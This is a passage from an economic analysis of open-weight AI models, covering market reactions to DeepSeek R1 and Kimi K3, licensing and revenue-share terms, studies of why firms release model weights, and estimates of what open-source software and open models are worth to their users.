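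### How stock markets reacted to R1 and K3

Share prices suggest who investors think will lose when a strong open model appears. Taboga compared price changes around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, measuring from the close of the first day of each window to the close of the last. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but he started its window on 24 January because prices moved only after investors had seen early usage data and analyses.

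| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 very cheaply, and investors concluded that the industry might need fewer chips. Moonshot made no such claim about K3, which cost customers nearly as much to use as the leading closed models. Taboga thinks investors instead saw Moonshot as one more credible supplier of the same product. Zhipu had the most to lose because its GLM-5.2 had until then been the highest-scoring open model on a widely used index.

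Alibaba and Tencent also publish good open models, but their shares hardly moved. Both have cloud services, customers and popular apps that benefit when models become cheaper. Taboga argues from this that open weights shift profits, as open-source software did, from companies that sell only models to companies that own complements such as computing capacity and applications.

The first episode fits this theory less well. Chips are a complement of free models, so Nvidia should have gained from R1, but its shares fell far more than those of the other companies in the table. Its later sales fit the theory better, as revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later. The fear that R1 would reduce demand for chips was therefore wrong, and investors may have misjudged K3 just as badly.

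Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these movements. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He says the declines are not an upper limit on the models' effects, since other news could have raised prices and offset part of those effects. A fall of 35% is too large for the general market to explain, but other news about Chinese AI companies could have contributed. Zhipu and MiniMax were not listed in January 2025, so nobody knows whether R1 would have hurt them too.

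### Scarce chips and higher prices

DeepSeek's R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens when it came out, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Moonshot charged $15 for K3, more than three times the price of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared. Customers still bought it, and within 48 hours Moonshot had too little computing capacity to accept new subscribers, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*.

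DeepSeek cut its prices and then raised them in 2026. In May it started a price war with a permanent 75% discount on V4, and at the end of June it announced a surcharge for busy hours (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). In August it raised the output price of V4-Pro, its best model, from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably".

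The August increase looks less dramatic next to the earlier discount. If $0.87 was the price after a 75% cut, V4-Pro had previously cost about $3.48. Peak prices apply for seven hours a day, according to 中国证券报's *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026). A customer who used the model evenly around the clock would therefore pay an average of

(7 × $3.96 + 17 × $1.98) ÷ 24 = $2.56,

nearly three times the August price but still a quarter below the one before the cut. DeepSeek seems to have tried a very low price and found that it could not serve everyone who wanted the model.

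Zhipu had the same problem earlier. It raised its usage prices by 83% between the end of 2025 and March 2026, and demand still exceeded supply. It has since moved much of its work to Chinese-made chips and says the cost of producing a token fell by 80% in the first half of the year. In August it released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. Mo and Baptista report for Reuters that competitors such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were also cutting prices, so Zhipu may have to pass on much of the saving to its customers.

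If a developer charges more for access to its open model, customers should move to other hosts, but they move slowly when those hosts are also short of chips. The shortage therefore protects DeepSeek and Zhipu from some of the competition that an MIT licence allows.

### Charging companies that host the model

Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 placed very few conditions on commercial use. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps this rule and also requires hosts with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to have a separate agreement with Moonshot.

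The limit applies to all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, not just their income from K3, so Amazon would need an agreement even to sell a few dollars' worth of K3's answers. Interconnected calls the limit "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. The licence exempts purely internal use by companies of any size, so a bank can run K3 for its own staff for free. An app maker can also build the model into a product without an agreement if neither it nor an affiliate sells access to models.

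In August 2026, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*.

Such a deal is attractive to a company that lacks chips. Suppose customers want to buy $1 billion of a model's answers a year, and chips cost 60 cents for each dollar of sales. The developer can serve only $300 million of this demand. If it keeps the model closed, it earns $120 million before development costs and turns the other customers away. If hosts serve those customers and pay the developer 30% of their sales, it earns another $210 million without buying more chips.

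The table compares this with a developer that has enough chips to serve everyone. It assumes that hosts make $700 million in sales whenever the weights are open, and that prices stay the same.

| Yearly profit before development costs | Chips for $300 million of sales | Chips for $1 billion of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $120 million | $400 million |
| MIT licence | $120 million | $120 million |
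| Licence with a 30% share | $330 million | $330 million |

The developer with few chips loses nothing by releasing its weights and gains a lot if it gets a revenue share, while the developer with plenty of chips does best by keeping its weights closed. Moonshot may therefore have less reason to publish weights if it spends the money from its share sale on computing capacity.

A revenue share would still have to bring in a lot of money to pay for new models. If Moonshot spent as much on research as Zhipu, about $634 million a year, a 30% share would cover it only once hosts sold $2.1 billion of K3's answers a year. Hosts might not accept 30%, because in the example above they would keep only 10 cents of each dollar after paying for chips and Moonshot's share.

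The new terms also expose Moonshot to American sanctions. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat the download of free weights as an exempt transfer of information, which the government could not easily block. A revenue-sharing contract is a business transaction, and Interconnected points out that American hosts could no longer sign or honour one if Washington put Moonshot on a sanctions list. DeepSeek and Zhipu ask for no such contract, so Washington would find it harder to stop American companies from running their models.

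The MIT licence has not kept Zhipu from growing, either. Revenue from its platform rose from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million a year later. Customers may want its subscriptions or early access to new versions, or they may use Zhipu because other hosts have no spare chips. If chips become easier to rent, hosts will be able to undercut DeepSeek and Zhipu without paying for any of their research, as cloud companies did to MongoDB. Both companies could respond by putting a revenue limit in the licences for their next models, although anyone could still host the current ones for free.

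## When firms release weights: formal models and statistical tests

The histories of Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese laboratories suggest that companies release a model's weights when keeping them closed would earn little, but a few well-known cases can fit many explanations. Economists have also looked for patterns across many releases and built formal models of the decision to release.

### A lead over the best open model

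For *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi took 86 language models from a catalogue kept at Stanford University and noted which ones their developers had opened. He measured quality by the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which random guessing earns 25 points out of 100. He then subtracted the score of the best open model available when each model came out. In simplified form, he estimated

chance of release = constant + a × lead over the best open model + b × score + c × for-profit developer + d × large technology company.

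A 10-point lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of release. The score itself made almost no difference once Habibi controlled for the lead. This fits the idea that L, the profit from staying closed, depends on what customers can already get for free.

For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to open a model than universities and non-profits. Google, Meta and Microsoft, the only large technology companies in the sample, were 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, which made them about as open as the non-profits.

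These results are probably less certain than they look. The same few companies made many of the 86 decisions, often under a single policy, and Habibi's margins of error do not account for this. Only three of the companies are large technology companies, so Meta's policy on Llama could explain much of the difference between them and the others. Safety concerns could also explain the link between lead and closure, because a new model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one.

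MMLU has also become a poor measure of the gap between open and closed models. Once the best open model scores above 90%, no closed model can lead it by 10 points, no matter how much better it is at harder tasks.

### Outside research after Llama

Companies gain from outside contributions only if a release leads people to do more work. Habibi tested this with Meta's first Llama model, announced on 24 February 2023. He compared the weekly GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers outside Meta with that of about 4,800 programmers who had worked on large projects unrelated to AI. After the announcement, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group's, depending on the method and period.

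The percentages give every researcher equal weight, so a rise from one contribution a week to three counts as a 200% increase. The absolute increase was 0.78 contributions per researcher per week. Habibi's regression for count data seems to imply an increase of only about 13%, if its coefficient is a ratio, as its size suggests.

It is hard to attribute the whole increase to Llama because ChatGPT was already three months old, researchers were already becoming more active, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, when he ended his analysis the day before GPT-4 came out, but he does not claim to have measured Llama's exact effect.

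Better evidence that people used Llama comes from the models they built. Somebody leaked Llama's weights in March 2023. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, reports that by the end of that year, start-ups and academic groups had based 30% of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants. Some of these groups would have built on another open model if Llama had stayed closed, so the figure is a better measure of Llama's popularity than of how much extra research the leak caused.

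### Company size and openness

In Habibi's formal model, a company owns some of the applications that can use its language model, and outsiders own the rest. If the company opens the language model, outsiders improve it, which makes the company's own applications more profitable. If it keeps the language model closed, it earns licence fees from outsiders but doesn't get their improvements.

A simple version shows how the company's share of applications, m, affects the choice. Suppose outsiders' improvements would add $100 million × (1 − m) to the profits of all applications together, and the company receives the share m of this. By opening the model, it gives up licence fees of $20 million × (1 − m). Its net gain in millions of dollars is

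(1 − m) × (100m − 20).

A company with 10% of applications would lose $9 million by opening the model, because it has few products that could benefit. One with 60% would gain $16 million. One with 95% would gain less than $4 million, because few outsiders are left to contribute. The willingness to open a model therefore rises and then falls with size, following an inverted U.

Habibi found the same shape by solving his full model numerically with illustrative values, which shows that it can occur but not that it must. He also used patents to argue that even the largest companies own a modest share of applications. IBM's patents on generating language fell into 25% of the technical categories in that field, and Microsoft's fell into 12%. If so, large technology companies are near the middle of the inverted U, which would help explain why they released more models than other businesses.

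Releases since 2025 fit this part of the theory badly. Under the theory, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu should have preferred to sell access because they have few applications of their own, yet they released their best models. Habibi also expected only large companies to keep developing new models once good open ones existed, but Moonshot built Kimi K3 when it could have used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for free. His model leaves out venture capital, foreign customers who refuse to send data to China, and developers with too few chips to serve everyone who wants to pay.

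Size also doesn't explain Meta's changes of course in 2026, since its share of applications can hardly have changed between April, when it closed Muse Spark, and October, when it opened a version of it. Habibi's findings about a model's lead explain these changes better, since Meta opened a model that Chinese models had already matched on many tasks and kept its best one closed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept their strongest models closed.

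### Immediate revenue and learning from users

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) asked whether a company recovers the cost of openness quickly or only later, through better models. They studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. All 95 had downloadable weights, so the study compares more open models with less open ones and cannot explain why a company keeps its weights closed.

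They measured three things:

- Adoption is the number of developers who built on a model in a given month, according to Hugging Face.
- Quality is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The median was 0.169 and the highest 0.575.
- Openness is the average of six scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, for the weights, the licence, disclosure of training data, disclosure of the model's design, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running the model.

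DeepSeek's R1 received an openness score of only 0.5 for its licence, although it was released under the MIT licence, which should earn a 1. Large models also lose points for needing special hardware, even when the developer has published as much about them as about smaller models, so an apparent effect of openness may partly be an effect of size.

In Jamison and Yu's two-stage model, each company first decides how open to make its AI models, and developers then choose which one to build on. The companies anticipate this choice, so the researchers estimated the second stage first. Openness attracted developers to weaker models but not to the strongest ones. For a model of median quality, raising the openness score by 0.1 increased adoption by about 48% relative to using none of these models. At a quality of 0.5, the same increase reduced adoption by about 10%. Jamison and Yu suggest that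 the strongest models need so much computing power that most developers rent access anyway.

They then looked at 62 pairs of successive models. When 100 more developers had built on a model, its successor tended to score 0.05 higher, which is a lot when the median is 0.169. The evidence for this link is fairly weak, because it passes only the loosest of the usual statistical tests, and a team that makes popular models may simply be good at making the next one.

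To put a value on the benefits, Jamison and Yu assumed that every company had chosen the most profitable degree of openness. At that point, a little more openness must cost exactly as much as it brings in:

cost of a little more openness = value of extra users now + value of a better model later.

They estimated that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs, and they attributed the rest to learning from users. The size of this remainder depends entirely on the assumption that companies choose the best level of openness for themselves. If a little more openness costs $10 and brings in $4 at once, a company that chose perfectly must expect another $6 in benefits, and learning from users is the only other benefit in the equation. The $6 would still count as learning from users if the company actually released the model to attract investors, recruit researchers or please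 a government, or if its managers had made a mistake.

The $10 is an estimate too, since nobody observed what openness cost these companies. Jamison and Yu assumed that each extra user was worth 2.5 units of immediate revenue, and calculated the costs that would make the companies' actual choices sensible on short-term grounds alone. When they used those costs to re-estimate the value of an extra user, they got 0.03. Repeating the procedure until the two values agreed did not give a stable answer. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed the estimated costs enormously, though the long-term part was always larger.

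They also tested the method on simulated companies and recovered the right values. But they programmed those companies to choose the most profitable degree of openness, so the test could not show whether real companies do.

The best independent evidence that firms learn from users is therefore the modest link between a model's popularity and its successor's quality. Even if popularity does improve the successor, rivals can use many of the same published methods and data.

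Jamison and Yu compared four companies separately and found a clear immediate gain from openness only for Alibaba's Qwen. The estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Alibaba's gain is plausible because it sells hosting for its own models.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Companies that build applications also learn from using a model, and what they learn can make it harder for them to leave. Xu, Wang, Chen and Xie studied this in the November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. By openness they mean everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and legal rights. A developer can be very open in this sense and still charge for using the model through its own service. Events in their model unfold in four steps:

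1. A developer sets a high or a low fee for its service and decides how much to publish.
2. An app maker adapts the model to its product. It does more of this when the fee is low and the published material is good, and it gains experience as people use the app.
3. A rival offers another model at the low fee. The app maker's experience helps only with the original model, but whatever the first developer published also makes the rival's model easier to adapt.
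4. The app maker chooses whichever model earns it more.

When both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the app maker stays with the original model if

k × Q ≥ η,

where Q is the amount of adaptation it did in the first period, k is how much it learned from each unit of this work, and η is the openness of the original model. The first developer earns most from one of three strategies, depending on k. The table uses the illustrative values in the paper, with 1.5 as the highest possible openness.

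| Strategy | k | First fee | Openness | First-period adaptation | App maker stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | No |
| Defend | 0.21 | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Yes |

If experience matters little, keeping the app maker would cost the developer too much. The developer publishes everything, charges the high fee while it can and lets the app maker leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When experience matters more, the developer can keep the app maker by publishing less, which makes switching harder (Defend). When experience matters most, a low fee is profitable because it encourages the app maker to do a lot of work with the model (Dominate). The app maker gets so used to the model that the developer can be quite open and still keep its customer.

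A company's openness can therefore fall and then rise as its customers become more attached to its model. A developer that publishes a great deal may have given up on keeping its customers or may be confident of keeping them, and the fee helps to show which.

### Why compulsory openness could raise fees

If a government requires the developer to publish everything, nothing changes under Harvest, and under Defend the app maker gains from better material at the same fee. But a developer that had chosen Dominate can no longer keep its customer, because full openness makes the rival too attractive. The developer then has no reason to invest in the relationship, so it raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5.

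With k at 0.26, first-period adaptation falls from 5.4 to 3.1, even though the model is now easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues measure welfare as the profits of all three companies plus the gains of the app's users. Their formulas give these results:

| Welfare | Developer chooses its openness | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 29.6 | 16.6 |
| Second period | 129.1 | 137.5 |
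| Total | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The second period improves because the app maker can adapt the rival's model more cheaply, but this gain does not make up for the first-period loss. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

The trap is small in this example, lowering welfare by about 3%, and it occurs only when k is between 0.257 and 0.267. The analysis covers values of k from 0 to 0.267, and below 0.257 the requirement raises welfare or leaves it unchanged.

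The trap can disappear if the experience an app maker gains with one model also lowers its cost of adapting the next. The developer then finds it harder to keep the customer, so it has less reason to offer a low fee in the first place. In the paper's example, the trap disappears once the coefficient on this transferable learning exceeds about 0.005, which is less than 2% of the highest k that the analysis allows.

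How much experience carries over in practice is an open question. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of 100 chief information officers, who reported that investment in prompts, safeguards and automated workflows can make changing models more expensive. But much of what an app maker learns, such as what its users want and how to test an answer, would be useful with any model. At least 2% of experience would probably carry over, which makes the trap a weak argument against requiring openness.

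The model also leaves out self-hosting and competing hosts. If a developer had to publish its weights under a permissive licence, other companies could run them and undercut its high fee. The analysis therefore applies best to a law that requires a developer to provide documentation and tools while it still controls access to its AI model.

Government subsidies for inference can also leave app makers paying more. In another of the paper's examples, a subsidy of 0.5 per unit of use can lead a developer to switch from Dominate to Defend, raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and publishing less. The app maker then pays more than before, even with the subsidy. This happens only for some values of k, and competing hosts would again limit the fee. A government would therefore be better protected against such fee increases if it paid for hosting open models than if it subsidised a single developer's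 service.

### What a company owns besides the model

Leisten (2025), whose theory Jamison and Yu summarise, puts more weight on current sales of complements. In the open version of his model, the developer gives the AI model away and earns money from a service such as hosting or an enterprise partnership. In the closed version, it sells access. Openness pays when the service is profitable enough and new applications bring it more customers. This describes Alibaba well but Meta's Llama less well, because Meta had no hosting business to gain from those applications.

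Azoulay and colleagues argue that patents and secrecy will not keep competitors out for long, but that a few companies can keep control of six complements a successful model needs: computing power for training, the means to serve users, safety procedures, influence over benchmarks, private training data, and feedback from large numbers of users. An outsider who downloads the weights gets none of these. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect a few large companies to dominate the development of general-purpose models, while newcomers mostly build applications.

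They thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant that used openness against its competitors. They had Meta in mind, but doubted that its commitment would last. Meta's closed release of Muse Spark in April 2026 supported those doubts. They were less right about newcomers, since Moonshot has trained one of the strongest open models. But Moonshot's shortage of chips after launching K3 suggests that control of computing power still matters a great deal.

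### Where the studies agree and conflict

The best-supported finding is that companies are less willing to open a model when it is well ahead of the free alternatives. Habibi found this in his data and derived it in his theory. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, where a developer shares revenue with a company that fine-tunes its product. The developer generally prefers to stay closed when its model is already good enough to sell before fine-tuning. This result concerns the model's quality, whereas Habibi's regression found that only its lead over free alternatives mattered.

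Jamison and Yu's results fit less well. They included an extra cost of openness for models near the frontier, but estimated it to be close to zero. They think the declining effect of openness on adoption had already captured most of it. Their sample also contained no closed models, which such a cost should affect most.

The studies differ more on who learns from openness. Habibi and Jamison and Yu assume that outside work improves the developer's next model. Xu and colleagues hold model quality fixed, so only the app maker learns, and the developer benefits because the app maker, its customer, finds it harder to leave. Both effects could occur at once, but they give a company different reasons to release weights. A company that wants better models should welcome anyone who experiments with its weights, including people who will never pay, while one that wants loyal customers should care mainly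 about those who use its own service.

Leisten's emphasis on current sales also seems to conflict with Jamison and Yu's small estimate of immediate benefits. However, their result for Qwen suggests that current sales do matter to a company that already runs a cloud service, while other companies must be hoping for later benefits.

The data are old for such a fast-moving industry. Habibi's data end around January 2024, before DeepSeek's R1, and Jamison and Yu's end in October 2025, before Meta closed Muse Spark. Xu and colleagues mention releases from 2026, but only as illustrations.

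Nobody has tested the revenue limits in the licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open. Habibi's model does not cover licences that combine free use with charges for large hosts. If hosts agree to pay, a company could release a model with a substantial lead and still earn something from it. That would weaken the link Habibi found between having a lead and keeping weights closed.

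## What free software and open models are worth to their users

A company deciding whether to release a product compares G with L, and neither includes what users gain without paying. Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. Free software has a price of zero and nobody counts all the copies, so researchers need other methods, and the results depend heavily on which one they use. A single working paper contains estimates of $177 million and $8.8 trillion for the value of open-source software.

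### Rewriting the same code once or thousands of times

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, draws on two main sources of data, according to The Stack. One is a 2022 census, by the Linux Foundation and a Harvard laboratory, of the open-source libraries that companies build into their products. The other is BuiltWith, which scans nearly nine million websites to identify the software they use.

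To estimate what a package would cost to write, Hoffmann and his co-authors counted its lines of code and converted them into hours of work with COCOMO II, a standard cost model from software engineering. They then priced the hours with wage data from many countries, according to *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*. With average settings, COCOMO II estimates

months of work = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.1.

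The exponent is above 1 because larger programs need more coordination, so twice as much code takes more than twice as long. A package of 10,000 lines would take one person 37 months. If a programmer costs $6,000 a month, writing the package again costs

37 × $6,000 = $222,000.

Now suppose 1,000 firms use the package and each has to write its own copy. The total is

1,000 × $222,000 = $222 million.

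For all widely used packages, the first calculation gives $4.15 billion and the second gives $8.8 trillion. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first, so the average package, weighted by cost, had about 2,100 user firms. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* that the estimate for all user firms ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Most of this range comes from wages, since Indian programmers are paid much less than American ones.

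The paper also finds that about 3,000 developers, or 5% of the total, account for 93% of the $4.15 billion and 96% of the $8.8 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Study*. These developers contributed to many packages, so a handful of very popular programs does not explain this concentration.

Divided among the 3,000 developers, the smaller total comes to about $1.3 million each, a believable price for ten or twenty years of a programmer's work. The larger comes to $2.8 billion each, far more than the economy would have lost if one of them had chosen another career, because somebody else would probably have written a substitute.

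### What firms would do without free code

The $8.8 trillion figure assumes that every firm would rewrite all the open-source software it uses, but many would find a cheaper alternative. Suppose the package in the example is worth $400,000 to each of 100 firms and $30,000 to each of the other 900. Its total value to them is $67 million, less than a third of the $222 million it would cost for each firm to rewrite it.

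| What happens if the free package disappears | Cost to the user firms | Cost to the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm rewrites it | $222 million | $222 million |
| The 100 firms rewrite it and the others go without | $49.2 million | $49.2 million |
| One company rewrites it and sells it for $30,000 | $30 million | $0.2 million |
| The firms share the cost of one rewrite | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |

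The last two columns differ when a company sells the package, because most of what users pay is profit for the seller, and only the rewriting takes up anyone's time.

A firm could always rewrite the code, so it would lose no more than the cost of doing so. The $8.8 trillion is therefore best read as a ceiling on the loss, at current wages, for the software and firms in the data. The assumption of current wages is itself doubtful, because at $60,000 a year per programmer, the rewriting would take about 147 million people a full year, far more programmers than the world has.

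*Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre 2024) is the best-known published criticism. Chad Whitacre, who then worked for the software company Sentry, accepted the $4.15 billion estimate but objected that the larger one leaves out the possibility of buying software, since companies would sell replacements if free programs disappeared. The figure is $177 million in an appendix to the paper that covers this case, where one firm recreates each program and charges for it.

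Whitacre is right that firms would buy the software, but they would pay more than $177 million. That is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the software once, so sellers with that income would never recover their costs. The realistic loss is between a few billion dollars and several trillion, depending mostly on how much sellers could charge.

Whitacre also rejected the paper's claim that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. The claim starts from the $3.4 trillion that companies spent on software in 2020:

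($3.4 trillion + $8.8 trillion) ÷ $3.4 trillion = 3.6.

This calculation assumes that nobody would buy a replacement, and it also adds a one-time cost to a single year's spending. If firms rewrote everything and used the new code for five years, the cost would average $1.76 trillion a year, and total spending would be about 1.5 times the actual figure.

Hoffmann and his co-authors argue that their estimate is too low because their data leave out operating systems such as Linux. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) adds that counting lines of code ignores maintenance and non-technical work. Both omissions are real, and OpenSSL's users, for example, needed people to review its code for years after developers wrote it. But even if the estimate included more software and more work, it would still assume that thousands of firms would each rewrite the same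 program, which is unlikely.

### Other ways to count the benefit

Another approach is to use the price of a similar commercial product. Shane Greenstein and Frank Nagle did this for the Apache web server in 2014, using a 1% sample of public web servers in the United States. They estimated that official statistics were missing between $2 billion and $12 billion of software. This method is closer to what Whitacre wanted, since it values a free program at what a buyer would pay. It still assumes that everyone who uses Apache for free would have paid, and that Microsoft would have charged the same for its server without free competition.

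National accounts, the statistics behind GDP, generally treat software that a firm writes for itself as an investment and value it at cost. Gizem Korkmaz, Carol Robbins and colleagues applied this method to 7.6 million GitHub projects in *From GitHub to GDP* (2024) and estimated that American investment in open-source software was $37.8 billion in 2019. That is nine times the $4.15 billion estimate, even though it covers only one country and one year, because it counts the effort that went into a great many projects that hardly anyone uses.

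In a 2021 report for the European Commission, Knut Blind and colleagues instead looked for a statistical link between open-source contributions and economic output. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) gives their main results, which were that open source added €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP in 2018 and that 10% more contributions would add 0.4% to 0.6% a year. Unlike the replacement costs, these are yearly figures.

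The two results are suspiciously similar. The EU's GDP was about €15.9 trillion in 2018, including the United Kingdom, and 0.4% to 0.6% of that is €64 billion to €95 billion. All open-source software should be worth much more than a 10% increase in contributions, so the first range seems to be the value of the increase. The implied return is also very high, since *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* compares the same range with only €1 billion of investment. Countries with many skilled programmers probably contribute more and also grow faster for other reasons, which could inflate the estimate.

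Data on individual firms show more modest gains. Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, found that free software raised productivity only in firms that already had complementary capabilities. In those firms, using 1% more of it raised productivity by 0.002% to 0.008%, so doubling its use would raise output by between 0.1% and 0.6%. These estimates account for the effort of making the software work, but they leave out any benefit that firms pass on to customers through lower prices.

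That trouble can be considerable. Wladawsky-Berger describes a 2025 Linux Foundation survey with 567 usable responses, in which the average organisation maintained 86 private versions of open-source components. Each version took about 60 hours of work per release, for a total of 5,160 hours per release. Respondents still put the benefits of open source at 4.8 times the costs. However, people who answer a Linux Foundation survey may view open source more favourably than most, and few of them are likely to have measured the benefits or the costs.

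### Prices and usage of open models in 2025

Open-weight models are easier to value than free programs because hosting providers charge for running them. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used these prices to estimate what customers could save by switching from closed models. Their data cover May to September 2025 and come from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to dozens of providers and adds a 5.5% fee.

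Open models handled about 21% of the tokens but brought in only about 4% of the revenue. Average prices explain the difference. An open model cost about 16% as much per token as a closed one, so its expected share of revenue was

(0.21 × 0.16) ÷ (0.21 × 0.16 + 0.79 × 1) = 4.1%.

Competition between hosts helped keep the price of open models low. Sixteen providers offered DeepSeek's V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Having several providers does not lower the price when the developer controls it. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

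Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Even among models with similar prices and test scores, open ones were used 63% to 88% less. When Nagle and Yue allowed the relationship between test scores and usage to differ for open and closed models, the estimates still showed lower usage for open models but were no longer statistically significant.

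### How Nagle and Yue arrive at $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue call a closed model dominated if, in the same week, an open model scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA by 75% to 67%, and on a programming test by 52% to 46%. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

They then moved all the usage of each dominated model to a better and cheaper open one. The saving is

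tokens used × (price of the closed model − price of the open model),

so a customer who sent a billion tokens to GPT-4.1 would save $1,820 by using Qwen. Usage of closed models that no open model dominated stayed where it was.

Several open models may dominate the same closed one. Nagle and Yue tried replacing the closed model with the best of these, the cheapest, and the one with the best ratio of performance to price, using four benchmarks. Across these choices, customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of their total spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%.

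OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market or less, so most of the final figure is an extrapolation. The investment firm Menlo Ventures had estimated spending on model access in the first half of 2025 at $8.6 billion. Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth to reach $35.1 billion for the whole year, and calculated that

$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion.

This implies that customers spent three times as much in the second half of the year as in the first. If spending had stayed level, the saving would be about $12 billion. But two other estimates of the market's size are higher, which raises the possible saving to as much as $48.3 billion.

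Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models were already saving their users. If each user of an open model switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, costs across the market would rise by only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. The saving was small because fewer people used open models than closed ones and because some closed models were also cheap. For comparison, Zhipu alone spent roughly $450 million on research and development in 2025.

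The smaller estimate holds the prices of closed models fixed, although their developers might charge more if customers had no free alternative. The savings from this competition could be very large. The estimate also excludes the value to people who run models on their own machines or use fine-tuned versions. Open models may therefore have been worth much more than $1.23 billion to their users and to users of closed models.

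### What customers may be paying extra for

A model can do better than another on a test and still be worse for a particular customer. Let q be everything that a customer values in a model and p its price. The customer should choose the closed model if

q(closed) − q(open) > p(closed) − p(open).

Nagle and Yue observed the prices and some benchmark scores, but not q. For GPT-4.1 and Qwen, the right-hand side is $1.82 per million tokens. For a 10,000-token task, that is less than two cents, or about two seconds of an employee's time at $30 an hour. GPT-4.1 is therefore the better buy, despite its higher price, if its answers take even a few seconds less to check.

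Switching also costs money. Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month and would save $182 a month by switching, but would first have to spend $1,200 on testing and rewriting its prompts. It would need more than six months to recover that expense, and by then there would probably be a better model to consider. A company that uses a thousand times as many tokens would recover the same expense within hours. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

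Some customers may be mistaken about open models. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed open models would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could read their queries even if the organisation ran the model itself. Correcting such beliefs would produce a real gain, but persuading a customer to give up reliability it values would not. Nagle and Yue list both kinds of explanation and say they cannot separate them. If half of the $24.8 billion reflects quality and switching costs, better information could save at most $12.4 billion.

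Mozilla's 2026 survey suggests that practical obstacles to using open models matter more than the models' ability. Among developers, 17% said the models were not good enough, while 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a problem and 24% named maintenance. Price lists and benchmarks do not cover these practical obstacles.

Customers may also get less than they expect from the cheapest host. He, Wen and colleagues (2026, *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*) tested six open models at different providers. The same model varied sharply in quality and availability between providers, and price did not reliably predict either. One provider's version performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Nagle and Yue paired the lowest price for each model with a benchmark score that may have come from a different copy of the model. They got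 similar results with the median price, but using the median does not correct for differences in quality.

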